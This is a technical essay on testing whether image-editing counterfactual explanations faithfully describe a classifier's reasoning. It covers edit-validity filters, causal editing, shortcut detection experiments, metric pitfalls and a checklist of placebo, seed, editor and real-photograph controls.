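*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies a stricter rule to pictures from which an editor removed one object. At most 20% of the picture may change, and at least half of the changed pixels must lie within the object's outline. In the example above, that would allow at most 100,000 changed pixels outside the object. Only 35.5% of the candidates from one dataset and 41.1% from another passed all the filters, although some were rejected earlier because the program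 found no suitable object to remove.

No threshold would have caught the lifeguard edit, because the mask would cover the whole person and a change of gender or build would count as part of the intended edit. The check also measures only where the pixels changed, so a ball that became blurred instead of round would pass. This may have lowered the 3DSRBench scores, because many of those questions depend on which way an object faces. If an editor redrew a chair without turning it, the check would accept the edit and the judge would treat the chair as turned.

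### Looking at the pictures

People can catch a change of gender inside a mask, but they are slow and don't always agree. Ding and colleagues had two annotators judge whether 128 edits were valid. The annotators agreed with each other on 86.7% of the edits, while the automatic check agreed with one of them on 89.8% and with the other on 95.3%.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because a check that accepted every edit would have agreed with the first annotator at least 78% of the time and with the second at least 87.5%. The first accepted and scored 100 of the 128 edits, and the second 112.

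Some bad edits remain even after strict filtering. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, the researchers inspected 141 examples and found the edit and its description correct in 87.9% of them. Three other people judged 60 pairs without seeing the automatic labels, and in 93.3% of their judgements the editor had removed the right object.

An error rate of 7% to 12% in the edits could account for most of the flips in a model's answers, because flips can be just as rare. In a sample of 500 pictures from the same work, removing an object changed the answer of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, in 9.4% of cases when it answered before explaining. The overall error rate doesn't show whether bad edits caused most of those flips. It therefore makes sense to first inspect the pictures where the answer flipped, along with a similar number where it didn't,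 without telling the inspectors which are which.

The LANCE study showed that the wording of the question also matters. Asking "Does this person look older?" is more likely to expose a side effect of the glasses edit than asking "Are all the changes relevant?" Even careful inspectors will miss changes too faint for people to see.

### What ought to change along with the concept

All these checks assume that somebody knows what should stay the same. An edit to a person's glasses should leave everything else unchanged, but it is less clear whether an edit that makes a brown-haired person older should also turn their hair grey.

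*Counterfactual Image Editing* (Pan and Bareinboim, 2024) uses causal relations to decide which other features may change with the one named. In its example, a set of face images contains mostly older men and younger women, so age and gender are correlated, but neither causes the other. Age does cause grey hair. An "older" edit should therefore leave the person's gender alone and sometimes turn the hair grey. An editor that has learned only correlations might turn a woman into a man and leave the hair brown.

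They describe a picture as the result of two stages. First, features such as age and hair colour arise from one another and from background factors that nobody observes. Then a second process turns all the features into pixels. To edit a picture $i$, one would keep the background factors fixed, set the age to its new value, work out the effects on the other features and redraw the picture. The result is a sample from

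$$P\big(I_{\text{age}=\text{old}}=i'\;\big|\;I=i\big)$$

which is the distribution of pictures $i'$ that might have existed if the person in picture $i$ had been old.

Pan and Bareinboim prove that images and their labels are almost never enough to determine this distribution, even when we know which features cause which.

The numbers in their example help to show why. In it, 40% of older people and 20% of younger people have grey hair. Take the 80% of young people whose hair isn't grey, and ask how many of them would be grey if they were old:

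- If everyone who is grey when young would also be grey when old, ageing adds another 20% of the population. That is $0.2/0.8$, or 25% of the young people without grey hair.
- If nobody who is grey when young would be grey when old, all of the 40% must come from the other group. That is $0.4/0.8$, or 50%.

The second possibility is biologically absurd, but both fit the data perfectly. More photographs of different people wouldn't help, because no photograph shows the same person young and old at the same moment. Pan and Bareinboim therefore settle for a weaker guarantee, that the edit preserves the features the user cares about in a way consistent with the causal relationships.

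Even a perfect causal edit may not explain a classifier well. It shows how the classifier would label the person in a photo if they were older, but it changes several signs of age together. Suppose the classifier gives the original face a 0.20 probability of being old. Adding only wrinkles raises this to 0.30, adding only grey hair raises it to 0.75, and adding both raises it to 0.85. The causal edit might show only the rise from 0.20 to 0.85. The separate edits show that the classifier relies mainly on hair colour, so it will probably misclassify young people who went grey early and older people who dye their hair.

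Isolated edits can look unnatural, and a classifier may respond oddly to a combination of features it has never encountered. This matters little for a young face with grey hair, because such people exist, but it is a serious concern for a baby with a beard. When the combination is plausible, the isolated edit seems better for finding out which feature matters. The causal edit is better for predicting what the classifier will do when the world changes. Under either account, an edit meant to make a person look older has failed if it also changes their gender.

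### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

Chest X-rays show why this choice matters. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube visible on the X-ray. A classifier trained on such images can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. It would then tend to miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

A causal edit that makes a collapsed lung healthy should also remove the drain, because a patient with healthy lungs wouldn't have needed one. But if both disappear and the label changes, we can't tell which one the classifier was using. The useful test image shows a healthy lung with the drain still in place. If the classifier still reports a collapsed lung, it is probably relying on the drain.

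An image generator trained on chest X-rays learns that collapsed lungs and chest drains occur together, so it may remove the drain when asked to remove only the collapse. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with separate masks for the region to edit and the region to preserve. This works when somebody can outline both regions, which is harder for conditions that spread through the lungs, where the disease and the features to preserve may overlap.

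Stammel and colleagues used the causal approach, which suited their aim of predicting performance on data from a different source, where related features change together.

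## Checking that the explanation describes the classifier and not the image generator

Suppose an editor adds glasses to a portrait, every check finds the rest of the face unchanged, and an age classifier's label flips from "young" to "old". The explanation that the classifier treats glasses as a sign of age is faithful only if the classifier's decisions depend on glasses. The classifier may instead have responded to a peculiarity in how this editor draws glasses, or to any repainting around the eyes. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) warns that counterfactuals made with generative models often look plausible without matching the classifier's decision logic.

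### What a single flip can support

The safest claim is that the classifier labels the edited picture differently from the original. Running the classifier on both pictures is enough to show this if it gives the same answer every time. Vision-language models don't always do so, so Spanos and colleagues had each Claude model label every picture seven times and took the majority answer.

Saying that the glasses caused the flip requires stronger evidence. The ideal test would compare the edited image with one that has the same repainted face but no glasses, though no editor can produce that second image exactly. Bender and colleagues (2026) count a flip as "verified" only if the classifier's label changes and the intended feature, as measured by an image encoder, moves in the requested direction. This excludes flips where the editor failed to draw the concept, but not flips where it drew the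 concept and something else changed the label.

The broadest claim is that the classifier generally relies on glasses. To support it, we need to measure the effect over many portraits, compare it with the effect of edits that shouldn't matter, and preferably test some unedited photographs. The size of the effect also matters. A classifier that changes its answer for 2% of faces does respond to glasses, but a developer would probably fix something else first.

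### The case for doubt

An image editor turns a word into a particular drawing, and the classifier responds to that drawing. Spanos and colleagues give the example of Stable Diffusion adding a blob that resembles a bus. A viewer would conclude that the bus changed the label, but the classifier may have reacted only to a shift in the pixel values. Photographs have a similar limitation, since each one shows a particular bus. If several editors draw different buses and the label changes each time, a quirk of one drawing is unlikely to be the cause. It also helps to show the same edited pictures to two classifiers. If only one changes its label, the difference must come from the classifiers, though this doesn't show whether that classifier is responding to the bus or to some other feature of the blob.

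A language model that proposes concepts tends to propose the ones people would expect. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), which studies language models that explain their own answers, notes that the changes that affect a prediction may differ from those a person would expect. The proposals can be treated as hypotheses and tested on the classifier, as in the editing stage that Zablocki and colleagues added. This protects against false entries on the list but not against missing ones, so a faulty classifier can still look sensible if the list contains only sensible concepts.

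Many methods also keep trying until the label flips. If an irrelevant edit has a 5% chance of flipping the label, ten independent tries will produce at least one flip about 40% of the time. The number of tries doesn't seem to matter for the counterfactual explanation itself, which claims only that a nearby picture with a different label exists. But it matters a great deal if someone uses the success rate to judge how strongly the classifier depends on a concept.

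Generated pictures may also fall outside the classifier's training distribution, so its predictions on them may be a poor guide to its predictions on photographs. LANCE provides some reassurance, since passing photographs through its editor unchanged hardly affected accuracy. But these reconstructions contain no new objects, so they test only part of the problem. Defenders can also argue, as in the dispute over LANCE's schnauzers, that a deployed classifier will be given unfamiliar pictures too.

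The last objection is that a flipped label shows that a change was enough to alter the decision, not that the classifier used the changed feature in its original decision. Suppose a driving classifier adds 2 points for a red light, 2 for a car ahead and 3 for a fallen tree, and returns "Stop" at 2 points or more. On an empty road it returns "Move", and adding a fallen tree flips the label. But the original decision depended on the tree's absence only in the way it depended on the absence of every other reason to stop. Removing objects can cause the opposite error, making a feature the classifier used look irrelevant. In a scene with both a red light and a car, removing either one leaves 2 points and the same label, although the classifier used both.

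The best reply is that users often want to know what would be sufficient, as when a customer who was refused a loan needs to know what would be enough to get it. To find faults, it helps to remove features as well as add them, to try removing them in pairs, and to record the classifier's score as well as its label. In the scene with a red light and a car, removing either one would have lowered the score from 4 to 2, which would have shown that the classifier depended on both.

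### The 2023 evaluation and its random classifier

*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Väth, Frühwald and colleagues, 2023) reports large-scale tests of some of these doubts. They studied gradient-based methods without text prompts, so their results apply only indirectly to concept edits. Their main setup follows DVCE, which uses the gradient of a robust classifier.

The experiment produced 92,400 pictures for seven classifiers. Six were trained on ImageNet pictures, either to recognise objects or to extract features. The seventh was an untrained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, with random weights. In the main comparison, each of 300 photographs is edited towards a related class, such as from cheetah to leopard.

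To check whether an edited cheetah really looked like a leopard, it was shown to the other trained classifiers, called oracles. An adversarial pattern made for one classifier should lead the others to predict "leopard" less often than real leopard spots would. The table gives the lowest and highest share of pictures that any oracle assigned to the target class. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look to a pretrained network, so a lower value means a closer match. The FID values come from a smaller set of features than usual, so they can't be compared with those from other papers.

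| Classifier being explained | Success rate (%) | Oracles that agree (%) | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 84 | 66–76 | 0.38 | 1.87 |
| AlexNet | 99 | 32–43 | 0.32 | 1.16 |
| U-Net encoder, trained on noisy pictures | 99 | 36–57 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| ConvNeXt | 95 | 28–54 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Swin | 90 | 30–64 | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| SimCLR, features learned without labels | 45 | 7–20 | 0.34 | 3.16 |
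| AlexNet with random weights | 0 | 14–23 | 0.26 | 1.18 |

Only the robust classifier largely passed the oracle check, at about 70%. For ConvNeXt, the method flipped 95% of the labels, but no oracle agreed with more than 54% of the edits. Väth and colleagues conclude that most of these pictures are adversarial examples. They don't blame the method, because they think the pictures correctly show that the classifiers rely on features with little bearing on the class.

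The oracle check measures whether an edited picture looks like the target class to other classifiers, which is different from whether the edit is faithful to the classifier being explained. Suppose a classifier recognises smiles by a copyright tag in the corner. An edit that adds only the tag would be an excellent explanation, but an oracle would accept it only if it also relied on the tag. A low oracle score could therefore mean that the edit is adversarial noise or that it reveals a dependence peculiar to this classifier.

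The random classifier gives clearer evidence. It has learned nothing about leopards, so Väth and colleagues expected its gradient to produce no meaningful changes. The classifier's label never flipped, but the oracles assigned almost 20% of the pictures made for it to the target class. The method had therefore drawn recognisable leopards without any information about them from the classifier.

The leopards came from the robust classifier's gradient. When Väth and colleagues removed that gradient, the average share of the random network's pictures that the oracles accepted fell from about 19% to about 1%. Removing it also had a large effect on the trained classifiers. ConvNeXt's success rate fell only from 95% to 83%, but the oracles' agreement fell from 28–54% to 1–20%. Most of what made ConvNeXt's pictures look like the target class therefore depended on the robust classifier.

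Väth and colleagues recommend discarding every picture that fails to flip the classifier's label. Every method should do this, and it would have removed all of the random network's pictures. But misleading pictures can still pass when the classifier is trained, because a faint pattern can flip the label while the robust classifier supplies the visible spots.

Väth and colleagues' results also depended on the choice of target. For less closely related pairs of classes, such as an animal and a kind of food, the success rate fell from 95% to 72% for ConvNeXt and from 90% to 55% for Swin, and the oracles agreed less often.

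### Classifiers with a planted shortcut

A random network has nothing to explain. A more informative test is to train a classifier to use a known shortcut, and then see whether the explanation reveals it. In their 2025 study, Bender and colleagues did this with three sets of pictures:

- **Faces with a tag.** They added a small mark like a copyright tag to the bottom right corner of CelebA portraits, so that it correlated with smiling.
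- **Squares.** In simple computer-made pictures, the right answer depends on the brightness of a small square. The brightness of the background correlates with it and covers more pixels, so the classifier learns to use the background.
- **Tissue samples.** All the malignant samples in the training set came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another, so a classifier could learn to recognise the hospital.

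They compared ACE, DiME, FastDiME (a faster version of DiME), and their own method, SCE. None of these uses text. SCE trains a copy of the classifier whose output changes more smoothly, follows the copy's gradient through a diffusion model, and prevents the second counterfactual for a picture from repeating the changes in the first. Without the smoother copy, SCE flipped only 2% of the labels on the squares.

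Their study takes three standards for explanations from earlier work on expert systems: fidelity (the explanation describes what the model does), understandability (it changes few things) and sufficiency (it gives enough information to act on). One fidelity measure uses a second copy of the classifier, trained to imitate the original from a different random start. An edit that flips the original's prediction by exploiting a quirk in its weights should often fail to flip the copy's. The "non-adversarial rate" is the share of successful edits that also flip the copy's prediction.

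Bender and colleagues also measured whether the explanations could help to repair the classifier. A simulated user, who knows the right answers, looks at each edited picture. If only the shortcut changed, the picture joins the training data with its original label, and the classifier trains again. The improvement is

$$\text{Gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy after}-\text{accuracy before}}{\text{error rate before}}$$

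measured on pictures without the planted correlation. If the error rate falls from 20% to 10%, the gain is 50%. These are the results for the ResNet-18 classifiers, all in percent:

| Test | Method | Success rate | Flips that hold in the copy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces with a tag | ACE | 34.0 | 55.9 | 37.8 |
| | DiME | 88.5 | 12.4 | 3.0 |
| | FastDiME | 57.5 | 14.8 | 8.3 |
| | SCE | 94.0 | 100.0 | 69.6 |
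| Squares | ACE | 3.4 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| | DiME | 31.9 | 28.4 | 9.3 |
| | FastDiME | 24.0 | 36.7 | −3.3 |
| | SCE | 100.0 | 96.1 | 93.4 |
| Tissue samples | ACE | 56.5 | 29.2 | 7.0 |
| | DiME | 93.0 | 44.6 | −3.8 |
| | FastDiME | 77.5 | 60.0 | 16.3 |
| | SCE | 53.0 | 100.0 | 22.0 |

DiME's success rate on the faces was 88.5%, but only 12.4% of those flips held in the copy, which leaves about 11 robust flips per 100 portraits. Retraining on DiME's pictures removed only 3% of the classifier's errors. On the tissue samples, ranking the methods by success rate would almost reverse their order by gain, since DiME had the highest success rate and the lowest gain, while SCE had the lowest success rate and the highest gain.

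The squares allow a more direct check, because Bender and colleagues knew that the classifier mainly used the background. They measured how often each method's flips changed the background and divided this by how often the classifier relied mainly on the background. DiME scored 0% and SCE 103.9%. DiME flipped almost a third of the labels without revealing the importance of the background.

SCE's lead is probably smaller than it appears in the table. SCE searches for edits using one imitation of the classifier, and the non-adversarial rate is measured on another, so SCE has an advantage on that measure. The gains don't have this problem, but they have proved unstable. When Bender and colleagues repeated the squares test in 2026 with four random seeds, DiME's average gain was 69.1%, up from 9.3% a year earlier, and FastDiME's was 66.3%, up from −3.3%. ACE averaged 38.8% with a standard deviation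 of 38.8 points, as it would if two runs gained nothing and two gained about 78%.

DiME's explanations hardly seem to have improved between the two studies. It produced robust flips for about 9% of the pictures in the first and 8% in the second, so the difference in gain probably comes from the retraining procedure. DiME's result also shows that a large gain doesn't require many robust flips, perhaps because a few useful pictures are enough to correct such a simple classifier. The first study's conclusion that success rate is a poor measure of faithfulness still looks right, but its exact ranking of the methods needs more evidence.

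### How good scores can accompany a wrong explanation

Success rate, FID and closeness can all be excellent when the explanation is wrong, because none of them depends on the explanation. The success rate is computed only from the classifier's labels, and the other two only from the pictures. Suppose a method edits photographs of cats so that the classifier labels 98% of them "dog", and the edited pictures are realistic and very close to the originals. The edits give each cat a collar and a slightly longer muzzle. If one researcher reported that the classifier relies on collars and another that it relies on muzzles, both would report the same three scores.

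The mistake is easiest to make when the real cause is faint. In the experiment with tagged faces, an edit could widen the smile and also leave a pale mark in the corner that the classifier treats as the tag. The label would flip, few pixels would change, and the face would look natural. Most viewers would expect the classifier to recognise smiles, and would report that it does.

The random network's results show that counterfactual pictures can be realistic and close to the originals without a trained classifier. Its pictures were closer to the originals (LPIPS 0.26) than those of any other classifier in the study, and their FID was better than the robust classifier's and about the same as the trained AlexNet's. Only the success rate of zero indicated a problem, and DiME's results on the tagged faces show that the success rate can mislead too.

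Papers still use these scores to compare methods. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, from July 2026, plots the flip rate against pixel distance and sFID, which helps to detect damaged pictures. As the older method in the comparison approached a flip rate of 100%, its sFID rose above 24, which suggests that it was damaging the pictures to get the last few flips. A bad score like this is a good reason to distrust a set of pictures, but even good scores are only weak evidence for the explanation.

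Bender and colleagues now describe the scores from their own 2025 study as "necessary but not sufficient", since a meaningless edit can score well if it transfers from one model to another. In their 2026 study they consider the gain first, then a random selection of pictures, and the scores last. Choosing the pictures at random is a simple improvement any paper could adopt.

### A protocol

No single test establishes that an explanation is faithful, but several quick ones can show that it isn't. Likewise, Ding and colleagues treat a failure on their own tests of vision-language models as evidence of a problem, and a pass as showing only that those tests found none.

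| Check | What to compare | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | The photograph and the editor's copy, with no change requested | Labels flip anyway |
| Placebo edit | The concept edit and an irrelevant edit of similar size | Similar flip rates |
| Random or swapped classifier | Explanations of classifiers that work differently | The same explanation for each |
| Several seeds | Different versions of the same edit | The effect depends on the version |
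| Second editor | The same instruction carried out by another model | The effect disappears |
| Planted shortcut | The explanation and the known fault | The method misses the fault |
| Real photographs | Unedited pictures with and without the concept | The classifier treats them alike |

#### Placebo edits

A placebo edit should repaint about as much of the picture as the concept edit, in a similar place, without adding anything relevant. If the concept is glasses, the researcher could repaint the skin around the eyes or put a small sticker on the cheek. The repainting tests the effect of editing that part of the face, and the sticker tests the effect of adding a new object. Researchers should use both, because a classifier may respond to stickers. They should choose the placebos before seeing results and give them as many tries as the concept edit.

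Here is an example with invented numbers. An editor adds glasses to 200 portraits, and 60 labels flip from "young" to "old". The placebo edit flips 30 out of 200. The flip rates are 30% and 15%, so the estimated effect of the glasses is 15 percentage points. If the two sets of portraits are independent, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30\times0.70}{200}+\frac{0.15\times0.85}{200}}\approx0.041$$

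and the 95% interval is 15 points plus or minus 8, or about 7 to 23. The success rate of 30% on its own would have made the effect look twice as large. With only 50 portraits in each set and the same rates, the interval would run from about −1 to 31, so the glasses might have had no effect at all.

Using the same 200 portraits for both edits is usually better, but the interval for the difference in flip rates then depends on how many portraits flip with both. If 20 portraits flip with both edits, 40 with only the glasses and 10 with only the placebo, the interval is about 8 to 22 percentage points. If each edit flips the same total number of portraits but none flips with both, the interval widens to about 6 to 24 points. Researchers should therefore publish the result for each portrait as well as the totals.

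The example doesn't show in which portraits the glasses caused the flip. A portrait that flips with the glasses but not with one placebo might have flipped with a different placebo. To make a claim about one person's picture, the researcher would need to repeat both edits on that picture many times.

#### Changing the classifier

If an explanation describes the classifier, a very different classifier should get a different explanation. Researchers have long used this test on heat maps, which mark the pixels that influenced a decision. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes how guided backpropagation, a popular technique, gives much the same map even after someone replaces all the network's weights with random numbers. The map mostly shows edges in the picture. In another version of the test, researchers train the classifier on shuffled labels, after which an explanation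 should no longer pick out the features that distinguish the real classes.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) applies the test to a method that changes the picture itself. As more layers of a bird classifier were randomised, the edits first moved towards seemingly random targets and then stopped changing the picture. This is how a method should behave, although *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that passing such tests is necessary but not sufficient.

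Text-driven methods can pass a test with a randomly weighted network too easily, because the network may give nearly every picture the same label, in which case no edit changes the label and the method returns nothing. Comparing two trained classifiers is a harder test, especially if both are accurate but use different features. For TIME, these would be two smile classifiers that label portraits almost identically. The researcher should compare the whole result, including the chosen concept and the final picture, because an editor with a fixed instruction to add glasses will draw the same glasses for any classifier.

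Planting a shortcut in the training pictures gives a pair of classifiers with a known difference. One trains on pictures where the shortcut predicts the label, and the other on pictures where it doesn't. If the first classifier learned the shortcut, the explanation should show it for that classifier and not for the second. In their 2026 study, Bender and colleagues made the shortcut agree with the label in 98% to 100% of the training pictures for their three main tests, and measured accuracy on a balanced test set. That test set can also confirm that the classifier learned the shortcut, which should be checked before counting a missed shortcut against the explanation.

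Most planted shortcuts are strong and easy to name, so a method can pass the test and still miss a faint texture. A shortcut that occurs naturally in photographs is more realistic than a pasted tag. Bender and colleagues made one by selecting training photographs so that jets of water distinguished fireboats from lifeboats. When testing a text-driven method, the prompts shouldn't mention the water, because the language model has to suggest it without help.

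#### Changing the editor

Generating each edit with several random seeds shows whether the effect depends on one lucky image. Versions of the same portrait are not independent, so if 40 people appear in five versions each, the sample size is still 40, and the researcher should average each portrait's versions before calculating a confidence interval. Varying the seed can also reveal more than one way to flip the prediction. SCE, which deliberately searches for different ways, stopped a classifier from detecting a smile either by covering it with heavy make-up or by outlining the face in black and leaving the smile unchanged.

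Repeating the test with a second editor can reveal quirks that the first editor produces with every seed. In *EDCT-Bench*, Ding and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with pictures from two editors, FLUX.2 Max and Gemini 3 Pro Image. The average scores for consistency with the edited pictures were 0.60 and 0.61 with one language model as judge, and 0.54 and 0.53 with another. As in their earlier test, the choice of judge affected the scores more than the choice of editor. But two editors trained on similar web images may share a stereotype, such as adding wrinkles along with glasses, in which case both will lead to the same wrong answer.

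#### Real photographs

Using unedited photographs removes the image generator from the comparison. Researchers can collect pictures with and without the concept, as Schrodi and colleagues did in part with young eagles, or take new ones, as Vendrow and colleagues did with a plate. Collected photographs may differ in more than the concept, since people who wear glasses, for example, also tend to be older. Photographs and edits can both be misleading, but usually for different reasons, so agreement between them is much stronger evidence than either alone.

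For glasses, the best test is also fairly easy to run. A researcher could photograph 200 people twice, a minute apart, with and without glasses, and compare the classifier's outputs. If the edits produced an effect of 15 points and these photographs produced none, the effect would most likely come from the way the editor draws glasses. For a change that nobody can stage, such as a different bone structure, edited pictures may be the only evidence, and the planted-shortcut test is then the best guide to how much to trust them.
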